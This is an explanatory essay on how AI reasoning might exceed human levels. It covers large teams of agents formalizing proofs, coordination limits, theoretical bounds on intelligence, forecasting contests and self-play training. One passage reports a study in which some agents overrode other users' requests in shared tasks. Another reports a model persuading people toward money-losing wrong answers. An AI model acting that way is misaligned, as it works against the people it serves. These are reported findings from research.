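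The number of copies a given sum will buy is also growing fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient software cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They also multiply the yearly gains from hardware (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and software (3 times), and round the result down to tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power. After ten years of such growth, operators could run about ten billion copies for each one running today. That figure is more an extrapolation than a forecast, because investment can't keep multiplying by 2.5 for long and newer models may need more computation per copy.

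Developers already run very large teams of AI agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had used 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a single problem, which adds up to about a century of continuous work.

### Two long proofs, checked by teams of agents

Some of the clearest examples of what many workers can do together come from *formalization*, which means translating a proof that mathematicians already accept into a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. A proof written for people skips steps that readers can fill in and relies on centuries of earlier results, all of which a formalization has to supply.

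Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected a formal version to take years. In August 2026, Anthropic produced one in 11 days using dozens of agents running its Claude model. The agents wrote about 6 billion tokens and proved some 30,000 intermediate theorems. Their human supervisor, Tianyi Peng, gave only occasional instructions about which part to do next.

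The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of what the others had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had designed. The platform keeps a graph of the statements the agents still have to prove and links each statement to the simpler ones it depends on. An agent can look up which statements are ready to work on. Each proof is in its own file, so agents don't overwrite each other's work.

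*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second attempt with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. One agent led 999 helpers. The agents claimed tasks and exchanged notes through a shared database. Each had its own virtual machine, because earlier teams sharing one machine had run out of memory or processing power at about 100 agents. This team finished in 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the time the first team took, and wrote a third as many tokens.

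The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding agents, because the second team also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove, and 47 smaller results from the first project. Going by the published figures, the first team wrote about 6,300 tokens a second in total and the second about 19,400, which is only three times as many from at least ten times as many agents. The rest of the ninefold gain came from needing fewer tokens, probably largely because of the newer model and the head start.

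One agent writing 100 tokens a second without a break would still have needed about 230 days to write as much as the second team did. At the public price of Claude Fable 5.2, the team's output would cost about $80,000, not counting the text the agents read. A company could decide to pay that to save seven months.

The classification of finite simple groups has a much longer proof. A group describes symmetry, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same, and all finite groups are built from simple ones. The proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete covers about 15,000 pages by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents to formalize it in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines of Lean. A team led by the computer scientist Georges Gonthier had taken six years, ending in 2012, to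 formalize one important part of it, a theorem with a 255-page proof.

People contributed more to formalizing the classification of finite simple groups than to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors and publish the plan they gave the agents at the start. The project also had to do more than copy the published literature. It had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in that literature, and one theorem needed a different route from the published argument.

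Both projects suit large teams unusually well. The existing proofs show how to divide the work, and an agent can use a statement before anyone has proved it, as long as somebody proves it later. Lean checks every piece, so no agent has to trust another. Software suits large teams less well, because a program can pass its tests and still be bad. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes an experiment at the coding company Cursor in which a team of agents built a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a demonstration but fell far short of a polished product.

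### How much does each extra agent add?

The philosopher Toby Ord compared teams of agents with a single agent that works for longer. He found that a team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total to reach the same performance (reported in Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*). Each member wrote about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could finish in about half the time. More generally, using ten times as many agents achieved as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. Economists see similar losses when more people work on the same research, and call this "stepping on toes".

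Ord's rule is that N agents achieve as much as one agent that uses N^λ times as many tokens as each of them, with λ (lambda) between about 0.5 and 0.7. If the rule held for 1,000 agents, they would finish 27 to 125 times sooner than one agent but use 8 to 37 times as many tokens in total. But the rule may underestimate very large teams. Ord notes that once a single agent has written more than its context can hold, around a million tokens for current models, software has to condense the earlier work and the agent loses detail. The two billion tokens in the second Fermat project would fill such a context 2,000 times.

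Teams look better when compared with the same number of agents working separately. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared folder for notes and files but assigned no roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team solved as many puzzles as four times that number of agents working separately, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Teams could also reliably solve some puzzles that no single agent could.

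Park and colleagues also asked four agents to make the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. The best program from agents working independently was 3,160 bytes long, and the best human solution was 2,461. The communicating team reached 1,957 bytes, with 99.4% accuracy. When one agent found a useful trick, the others could build on it, and they could all tell from the file size whether a change had helped. Independent agents could do better than communicating ones when there was no such clear measure of progress or when little computation was available.

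Communication takes much more computation as teams grow. If every agent reads what every other agent writes, ten agents have 90 one-way connections and 1,000 agents have nearly a million. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that token use grew with the square of the number of agents, while performance rose to a peak and then fell. In abstract algebra and formal logic, adding agents lowered performance from early on. With Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, accuracy fell by about 27% when the number of agents rose from one to eight, because inconsistent lines of argument interfered with each other. More capable models may be less affected, and a hierarchy with a database, as in the Fermat project, avoids most of the connections.

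A team's experience can matter more than its size. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) gave teams a memory that lasted from one task to the next. Larger teams usually did better, but with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a team of five overtook a team of seven after about the fifth task.

Agents have more trouble when they work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated everyday tasks such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests. A designated leader and clear priorities helped with the budget, and stopping agents from ordering before they had read their messages helped with the food order. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging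 multiagent systems* (2026) likewise reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when there is no hierarchy between them.

These failures look more like management problems than permanent limits on what teams can do. Companies have worked on similar problems for centuries, while developers have had only a few years. But a solution for one kind of work doesn't necessarily suit another, so better coordination takes ideas and trial and error as well as money.

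### When every copy makes the same mistake

A thousand copies of one model have the same knowledge and habits, so if one overlooks a possibility, most of the others probably will too. That probably makes them less able to correct each other's errors than a thousand people who answer a question independently.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ (rho), where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then averaging N agents is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

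effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between agents is 0.2, 16 agents are equivalent to four independent ones, and 1,000 are equivalent to about five, which is the limit for any number of agents. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes estimating the same kind of limit from a small trial, so that an operator can tell whether a larger team would add new evidence. The effect is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they do alone.

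Making agents more varied helps more than adding more of them. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents that differed in their model, instructions or tools could match or beat 16 identical ones. Operators can easily vary the instructions, but they have only a few leading models to choose from, and those models have trained on much of the same text.

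Shared errors do the most damage when agents settle a question by voting. They matter less when an external test can identify a correct answer, because then only one of a thousand attempts needs to succeed. But even a perfect test won't help if every copy lacks the same necessary idea.

### Work that has to wait

Even a perfectly coordinated team can't do every step at once. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates projects as graphs in which a step can begin only after the steps it depends on are finished. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time. If a project has 1,000 equally long steps and its longest chain has 50, a single agent needs 1,000 units of time, and no team of such agents can finish in fewer than 50. Adding agents can therefore speed the project up at most twentyfold, but faster agents can shorten it further because they finish every step in the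 chain sooner.

Faster thinking runs into a similar limit when a project has to wait for something other than thought. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the principle in 1967, for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If a fraction w of a project's time goes to waiting, and the rest becomes s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

Suppose the chemist's search for a synthesis route takes 100 weeks, including ten weeks of waiting for reactions. Thinking 100 times as fast cuts the other 90 weeks to 0.9, so the whole project takes 10.9 weeks and is only about nine times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would make it ten times as fast. If half of the original time was waiting, thinking 100 times as fast wouldn't quite double the project's speed, and if only 1% was, the project would be about 50 times as fast.

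Under Amdahl's law, the time spent waiting for experiments is assumed to be fixed, but a faster thinker could reduce it by planning each experiment more carefully, replacing some with simulations, or running twenty independent reactions at once. The last option needs more benches, chemicals and robots. Formalizing a proof involves almost no such waiting, because checking a step takes only computer time.

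## Can general reasoning rise above the human level?

There is no example of general reasoning above the level of the ablest people, so the case that it is possible comes mostly from theory and biology. In theory, intelligence can go far beyond the human level, and the human brain has limits that a machine wouldn't share. Some critics answer that people can already understand anything that can be understood. Others think that chance limits how well anyone can answer many important questions, and that people are already close to that limit. The forecasting contests of 2026 are a first test of that last claim.

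### A scale with a maximum

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that makes no reference to people. It gives an agent π (pi) the score Υ (upsilon):

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of [2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)]

An environment μ (mu) is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. One example is noughts and crosses, with a reward for winning. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has about a thousand times the weight of one with a 20-bit program.

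Without some weighting of this kind, no agent could outscore another. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all methods of searching for solutions do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally, a result known as the "No Free Lunch" theorem. Prediction works similarly. Suppose an agent has seen the digits 0101010101 and has to guess the next one. If every possible continuation counts equally, neither guess is better, because half start with 0 and half with 1. But a program that repeats "01" forever is shorter than one that repeats it five times and then does something else, so the weighting favours 0.

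The agent AIXI, which Hutter had described a few years earlier, has the highest possible score. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted as above. After each observation, it shifts weight away from the hypotheses that predicted something else. It then calculates the average reward of every possible plan across the remaining hypotheses, takes the first step of the best plan, and repeats the process. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it tries something unfamiliar whenever the information is worth more than the reward it gives up.

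AIXI would outdo people even if it had only the same information. A short program can produce a stream of digits that looks random to everyone, and AIXI would work out the rule after seeing roughly as many digits as the program has bits. But no computer can run AIXI, because that would require determining which programs ever produce an output, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

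Versions of AIXI that can run improve with more computing power, but the simplest ones improve very slowly. One of Hutter's versions evaluates only programs up to a certain length, and every extra bit of length doubles the work. At 100 bits, it would have to evaluate about 10³⁰ programs for each action. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation that needed much less computing power and learned simple games such as a version of Pac-Man. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a language model to predict text roughly approximates the half of AIXI that makes predictions, though they call the argument incomplete.

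The measure has weaknesses when applied to people and machines. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with a badly chosen language even AIXI behaves foolishly. Most of the environments in the sum also interest no one. And AIXI has unlimited time and memory for each decision, so better reasoning isn't the only reason it outperforms people. The theory makes it very unlikely that human intelligence is the maximum, but it doesn't provide a way to exceed it with a feasible amount of computation.

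### What physics, logic and complexity rule out

Physics also limits every possible machine. The physicist Rolf Landauer calculated in 1961 that erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Nvidia's B200 chip uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each simple operation. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, the chip would use tens of thousands of times the minimum, so this limit won't matter for a long time. The speed of light matters sooner, because it delays communication between distant parts of a large computer.

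Logic also limits reasoning. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Alan Turing showed that no single method can decide for every program whether it will finish. Neither result prevents people from settling particular cases, and mathematicians often prove that a given program will finish. The results also give people no advantage over machines unless human thought does something that no computer can, as the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed.

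Complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. No known method can guarantee finding the shortest route through every large set of cities in a reasonable time. Yet in 2006 a team including the mathematician William Cook found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. The theoretical limit concerns the worst case, and real maps have regularities that a good method can use. A route that is 1% too long is also often good enough.

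Many of these limits are conjectures, too. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, says that no method can solve certain logic puzzles in much less than exponential time. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations of it that AI systems produced in 2026. They conclude that the known limits can't be used to determine whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. The limits are too far away or too general to answer such questions.

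### The limits of the brain

Biology gives more specific reasons to expect that reasoning can rise above the human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a fifth of the power the body uses at rest. A larger brain would need more food, and a baby's head already barely fits through its mother's pelvis. Machines have neither constraint, and a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains.

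Evolution also had little time to improve human intelligence. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, in the last 0.2% of the history of life, and human brains have since roughly tripled in size. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation, since they started one about as soon as they could. It would be a strange coincidence if intelligence had reached its maximum at the same moment.

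People also differ widely in how well they reason. Almost everyone has the same kind of brain, but very few could have done John von Neumann's mathematics, even with the same teachers. The human level is therefore a range, and there is no obvious reason why its upper end should be the limit.

More power and more neurons don't guarantee better reasoning. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but most of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. The brain's limits may even have been useful. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people have to form deep, simplified models of the world because they can take in and communicate so little information. A machine without those limits might never need to form such models.

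### Did culture do most of the work?

The comparison with apes assumes that people are ahead because each person reasons better. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that the main cause is culture: people learn from one another and pass on improvements that no individual could have invented. One of his examples of intelligence failing to replace generations of experience is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived well there, partly on a fern called nardoo, which is poisonous unless prepared correctly. The explorers ate it without learning the full method and grew weaker even though their stomachs were full.

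In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half and to 106 chimpanzees. On problems about space, quantities and causes, both groups were right about 68% of the time. On social problems, such as copying a demonstrated solution, the children were right 74% of the time, about twice as often as the chimpanzees.

If Henrich is right, the step from apes to people is a poor guide to the step beyond human reasoning. A modest change in the brain may have had enormous effects because it allowed culture to accumulate, which can begin only once. Another improvement of the same size might therefore achieve much less.

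But culture can't be the whole explanation. Chimpanzees raised at home alongside human children never learned to speak, so the ability to absorb culture must depend on something in the individual brain. Two-year-olds are also far from fully developed, and adults reason about causes much better than any ape. And culture doesn't explain why people with the same education differ so much in what they can work out.

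### Selecting embryos

Genetics can give a rough idea of how much more intelligent the same kind of brain could become. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much IQ would rise if parents using in vitro fertilisation chose the embryo with the best genes for intelligence. They assumed that the genetic potential of siblings varies with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain would be 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

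| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | up to 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | up to 130 |

Selecting from a hundred times as many embryos only doubles the gain, whereas repeating the selection adds to it with each new generation. Laboratories could shorten a generation to months by growing eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, a technique that has worked in mice.

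These estimates assume that scientists can read an embryo's genetic potential accurately, and so far they can't. Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues calculated in 2019 that selecting embryos with the genetic scores then available would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average. In 2022, Aysu Okbay, Alexander Young and colleagues studied the genetics of years of education, rather than intelligence, in three million people. They found that roughly half of their score's predictive power reflected things other than a person's own genes, such as the home that parents with those genes provide, and that half doesn't help in choosing between siblings.

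These results make large gains from embryo selection look much further off, but they don't show that intelligence can't exceed the human range. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, and nobody has the favourable version of every one. Breeders have pushed other traits far outside their original range. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues found in 2014 that a 2005 breed of chicken grew more than four times as heavy as a 1957 breed on the same feed. Such chickens also tend to have weak legs and hearts, and variants that raise intelligence might have similar side effects.

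The larger figures don't have a clear meaning, either. IQ measures how a person ranks among others, and an IQ of 200 would be about one person in 76 billion. No one could calibrate a test at that level, so a gain of 130 points means little more than being smarter than anyone who has lived.

### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can, in principle, understand any thought a machine could have. *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) describes people as "universal explainers". Deutsch starts from the fact that a simple computer can run any program that a more complicated one can, given enough time and memory. If a brain can do the same, and understanding something is a kind of computation, then people can understand whatever can be understood. Other minds could differ from them only in speed and memory, and people can increase both by using computers. Deutsch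 thinks dogs are limited in a different way, because they can't create explanations at all.

Given enough time, a person with a pencil could in principle carry out every operation of a superintelligence. But if the system did 10¹⁸ operations a second, reproducing one second of its work at one operation a second would take about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Carrying out the steps also wouldn't amount to understanding them. Deutsch would reply that people don't need to copy the steps, because they can learn the finished explanation, often with the help of tools. That is plausible for explanations short enough to learn, but some may be too long.

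On Deutsch's view, a reasoning advantage can exist only if "ample time" means something like a lifetime, since with unlimited time it would become a speed advantage. The distinction between better reasoning and greater speed hardly matters in practice, because a conclusion that takes a machine an hour and the most capable person a million years is out of human reach in either case.

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence is "situational", meaning that it depends on a body, an environment and a culture rather than being a quantity inside a single mind. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, would probably manage badly. He adds that most people with an extremely high IQ achieve nothing exceptional, because circumstances limit what any individual can do, and that most human problem-solving ability lies in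 books, tools and institutions. Chollet has also compared intelligence to the roundness of a ball, which can't improve much once the ball is nearly round. On this view, the most intelligent people already come fairly close to making the best possible use of the information they have.

Chollet's first argument applies to a mind in isolation. An AI system can use the same books, tools and institutions as people, so its circumstances need not limit it any more than theirs limit them. His comparison with a ball is harder to answer. AIXI shows that there is a best possible way to use information, but nobody has measured how close people come to it.

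Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, take nearly the opposite view to Deutsch. They argue that human intelligence isn't general at all, because evolution fitted it to survival in the physical world, and that people feel general because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it isn't difficult to write a program that beats him easily. They conclude that humans are bad at chess, and call Carlsen good only because other people are worse.

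Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to an earlier version of this argument, saying that brains are general in Turing's sense because they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

If human intelligence is specialized, much better performance should be possible in tasks that evolution never rewarded, probably including higher mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at anything important that people do. But they doubt that one system could be good at everything, partly because of the "No Free Lunch" theorem. That argument is weaker, since the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including ones with no pattern. Real problems share much of their structure,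 so someone who learns algebra for physics can also use it in economics.

### Questions that chance decides

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines can far surpass people in games such as chess, but think that few real-world tasks are like this. They argue that in many real-world tasks, chance causes an "irreducible error" that no amount of intelligence can remove, and that people already perform close to this limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

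A little algebra shows what they mean. Suppose an event has a chance q of happening and a forecaster gives it a probability p. A common penalty is the squared difference between p and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. On average this comes to:

expected penalty = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

Only the first part depends on the forecaster. If the true chance is 70%, a perfect forecaster has an average penalty of 0.21, and one who says 60% has an average penalty of 0.22. Removing all the avoidable error therefore lowers the penalty by only 0.01.

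But the chance q depends on what a forecaster could find out and work out beforehand, so it isn't a fixed property of the event. Tomorrow's weather once looked like luck. According to a 2015 review in *Nature* by Peter Bauer and colleagues, useful weather forecasts have reached about one day further ahead every decade. There is a limit, probably at around two weeks, because tiny measurement errors keep growing, but for most of history human forecasters were far short of it.

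Evidence on persuasion has begun to count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz for money while a chat partner tried to influence their answers. A language model was more persuasive than human partners who could earn a bonus, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost the participants money. But the human partners weren't trained persuaders, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the prediction is right.

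### The forecasting contests of 2026

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, called forecasting a "great test case" for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. If AI reaches the level of the best people and then stops improving, there may be something special about the human level. If it keeps improving, people should expect the same in other skills.

The most careful comparison comes from the forecasting website Metaculus. In each contest, a team of ten professional forecasters answers about a hundred questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus hides their answers from the competing AI systems (bots), then compares the professionals' forecasts with the combined forecast of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability for the true outcome to the professionals'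 probability. If the bots forecast a 70% chance of an event, the professionals forecast 80% and the event happens, the bots score about −13.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for every contest so far.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
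| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the summer of 2026, the difference was far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual bots were slightly weaker than the team's result suggests, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Metaculus forecasters had earlier given a bot a 15% chance of winning. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. A bot that came third in spring was in fortieth place halfway through the summer.

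A third comparison is more contentious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had made their forecasts largely alone and hardly updated them, although they do best in teams that keep revising their forecasts.

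Some ForecastBench questions also include the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, and a system can do well by copying that price. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, matched those prices almost perfectly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the prices they saw. The superforecasters hadn't either, though they and one AI system came close.

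Finance may suit machines better because it offers so much data. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, reports that a system from the company Samaya beat analysts at estimating company earnings 40 times out of 50. But about three quarters of large American companies report higher earnings than analysts estimated, so a system could often win by guessing a little higher than the analysts.

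### A ceiling or a crossing?

People and machines could have nearly tied because both had reached the limit set by chance, or because machines were improving steadily and happened to be passing the human level in 2026. The average scores can't show which explanation is right, because they only compare the teams with each other. The change between the spring and summer contests was too small to show whether the bots were still improving.

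The results on individual questions are more informative. If both teams had known the true chance of every event, they would have given the same probabilities and tied on every question. In the spring contest, however, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The teams disagreed often enough that at least one of them must have been making avoidable errors. If one team gives 60%, the other gives 80% and the true chance is 70%, both would improve by averaging their answers. Metaculus could test this by scoring the average of the two teams' forecasts, and if the average clearly beat both teams, neither had reached the limit of accuracy.

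Forecasters also err consistently in one direction, which chance alone wouldn't produce. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts don't see this as a real failure. In the summer of 2026, the forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Experts also told Alexander that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chances of a stock market crash.

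The evidence therefore fits AI passing the human level better than it fits AI stopping there, but two close contests are too few to be confident. It is also unclear how much avoidable error remains. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be nearly right if the best possible forecaster would be only slightly better than today's.

Even if the bots clearly won, they might not be reasoning better than the professionals. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that the bots' main advantage is speed and capacity. De Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen, which builds such bots. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. In half an hour, a bot can do research that would take de Neufville a week, so it can calculate things that people have to estimate by intuition. A contest that gave the professionals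 the same documents and several weeks per question would come closer to testing reasoning alone.

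## Can training produce reasoning better than that of its human examples?

In board games, training has produced play far better than any human example, because a program can practise against itself and the rules determine the winner. The evidence for language models is more mixed. A model that copies many people can outperform every one of them, mostly because their mistakes cancel out. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models much more reliable, and it can teach them to combine skills in ways no example showed. Researchers disagree about how much of this ability the base model already had.

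### Outplaying the players it copied

A base model learns to predict what people write, which might limit it to reasoning no better than theirs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess. They took about a billion human games from the website Lichess and kept only those by players below a certain rating. They then trained small networks of 50 million parameters each to predict the next character of a game record. They gave the networks no board, rules or player ratings.

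A chess network trained on players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,500, and so did one trained on players rated up to 1,300. A player rated 500 points above an opponent normally scores over 90%, so the first network would have easily beaten the best player in its data.

The improvement depends on how the software picks a move from the network's probabilities. Suppose that in some position 40% of the players find the right move, and 5% make each of twelve different mistakes. A network that imitates them well gives the right move a probability of 40%. If the software picks moves with exactly those probabilities, the network blunders as often as the players do, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it can't then outperform the best of them. But the software can raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the *temperature*, and rescale the results so they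 add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the right move rises to 84%. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most popular move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

As with copies of one model, a vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. This may be why a third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did no better than those players. Stronger players' moves varied less in the positions the researchers could compare. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like a careless player rated 1,500, but that a player rated 1,500 doesn't play like a careless player rated 2,000.

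Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors isn't evidence of novel reasoning. Many players in the data could have found each good move, though none could have found so many in a row.

### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two ways besides averaging that a model can outdo the people in its training data. They invented a world of fictional people and places, so that no network could know about it beforehand, and simulated experts who each wrote about it with their own errors.

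When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right but made their errors independently, a network trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly, the same effect as in the chess result. In another experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mainly about those. A majority vote would fail if most people were wrong about most subjects in the same way. With enough experts, the network still got nearly everything right, an advantage in knowledge that arose because the people who wrote about a subject were mostly those who knew it.

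The last experiment comes closer to reasoning. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born, but no expert can say where the company's founder was born. The researchers trained a network on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts did know. The network then correctly answered 34% of the questions that no expert could answer, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts based on which names and relations occur together. When it could write down the intermediate fact first, it correctly answered more than 60%.

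A model can answer questions that nobody in its training data could, even though each fact it uses came from someone in that data. Abreu and colleagues say their scheme leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model would acquire an ability that none of its sources had. To acquire such an ability, a system has to try things that are not in its examples and find out which work.

### How AlphaZero improves on itself

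DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in 2017 without studying any human games. According to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), it trained by playing millions of games against itself, using Monte Carlo tree search to choose its moves.

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move (its *policy*) and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations, each following promising moves from the current position until it reaches one it hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the value into its record of every move along the way. A move counts as promising if its average is high, or if the network gives it a high probability and the program has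 rarely tried it. After the simulations, the share that followed each move is usually a better guide to the best move than the network's original probabilities.

Once the game is over, with a result z, the training procedure adjusts the network to lower this penalty for each position:

penalty = (z − v)² − sum over moves of [share of simulations × log(network's probability)]

The first part improves the network's estimate of who will win. The second lets the network immediately suggest moves it previously needed a search to find.

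Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%, because losing a queen is usually bad. The search tries the sacrifice a few times, finds that it leads to checkmate, and uses 70% of its simulations on it. Training then raises the network's probability for the move from 2% towards 70%. In later games, the network gives similar sacrifices a higher probability from the start, so the search can look further ahead and find better moves for the network to learn from.

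AlphaZero began with random moves and overtook Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of chips. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155 and lost six. DeepMind had used an earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero, to compare learning from self-play with learning from people. A network trained on experts' games was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within a day of training.

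Self-play also produced chess ideas that strong players didn't have but could learn. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted patterns from AlphaZero's chess network and showed examples to four leading grandmasters. All four then solved more test positions of the same kind than before.

Some of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search rather than the network's judgement. Its rating was 5,185 with search but only 3,055 when it played the network's first choice, which is lower than the rating of about 3,700 for the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A person with unlimited time could carry out a search too, so part of the program's advantage was speed.

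Games suit this loop unusually well. The rules provide a perfect simulator, so practice requires only computing time, and they determine the winner without a human judge. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, whereas a language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens at every step. An opponent of the right strength is always available. A beginner can learn something even from random play, because some of those games have a winner, but may learn nothing from a million failed attempts at an unsolved problem in mathematics.

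### How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

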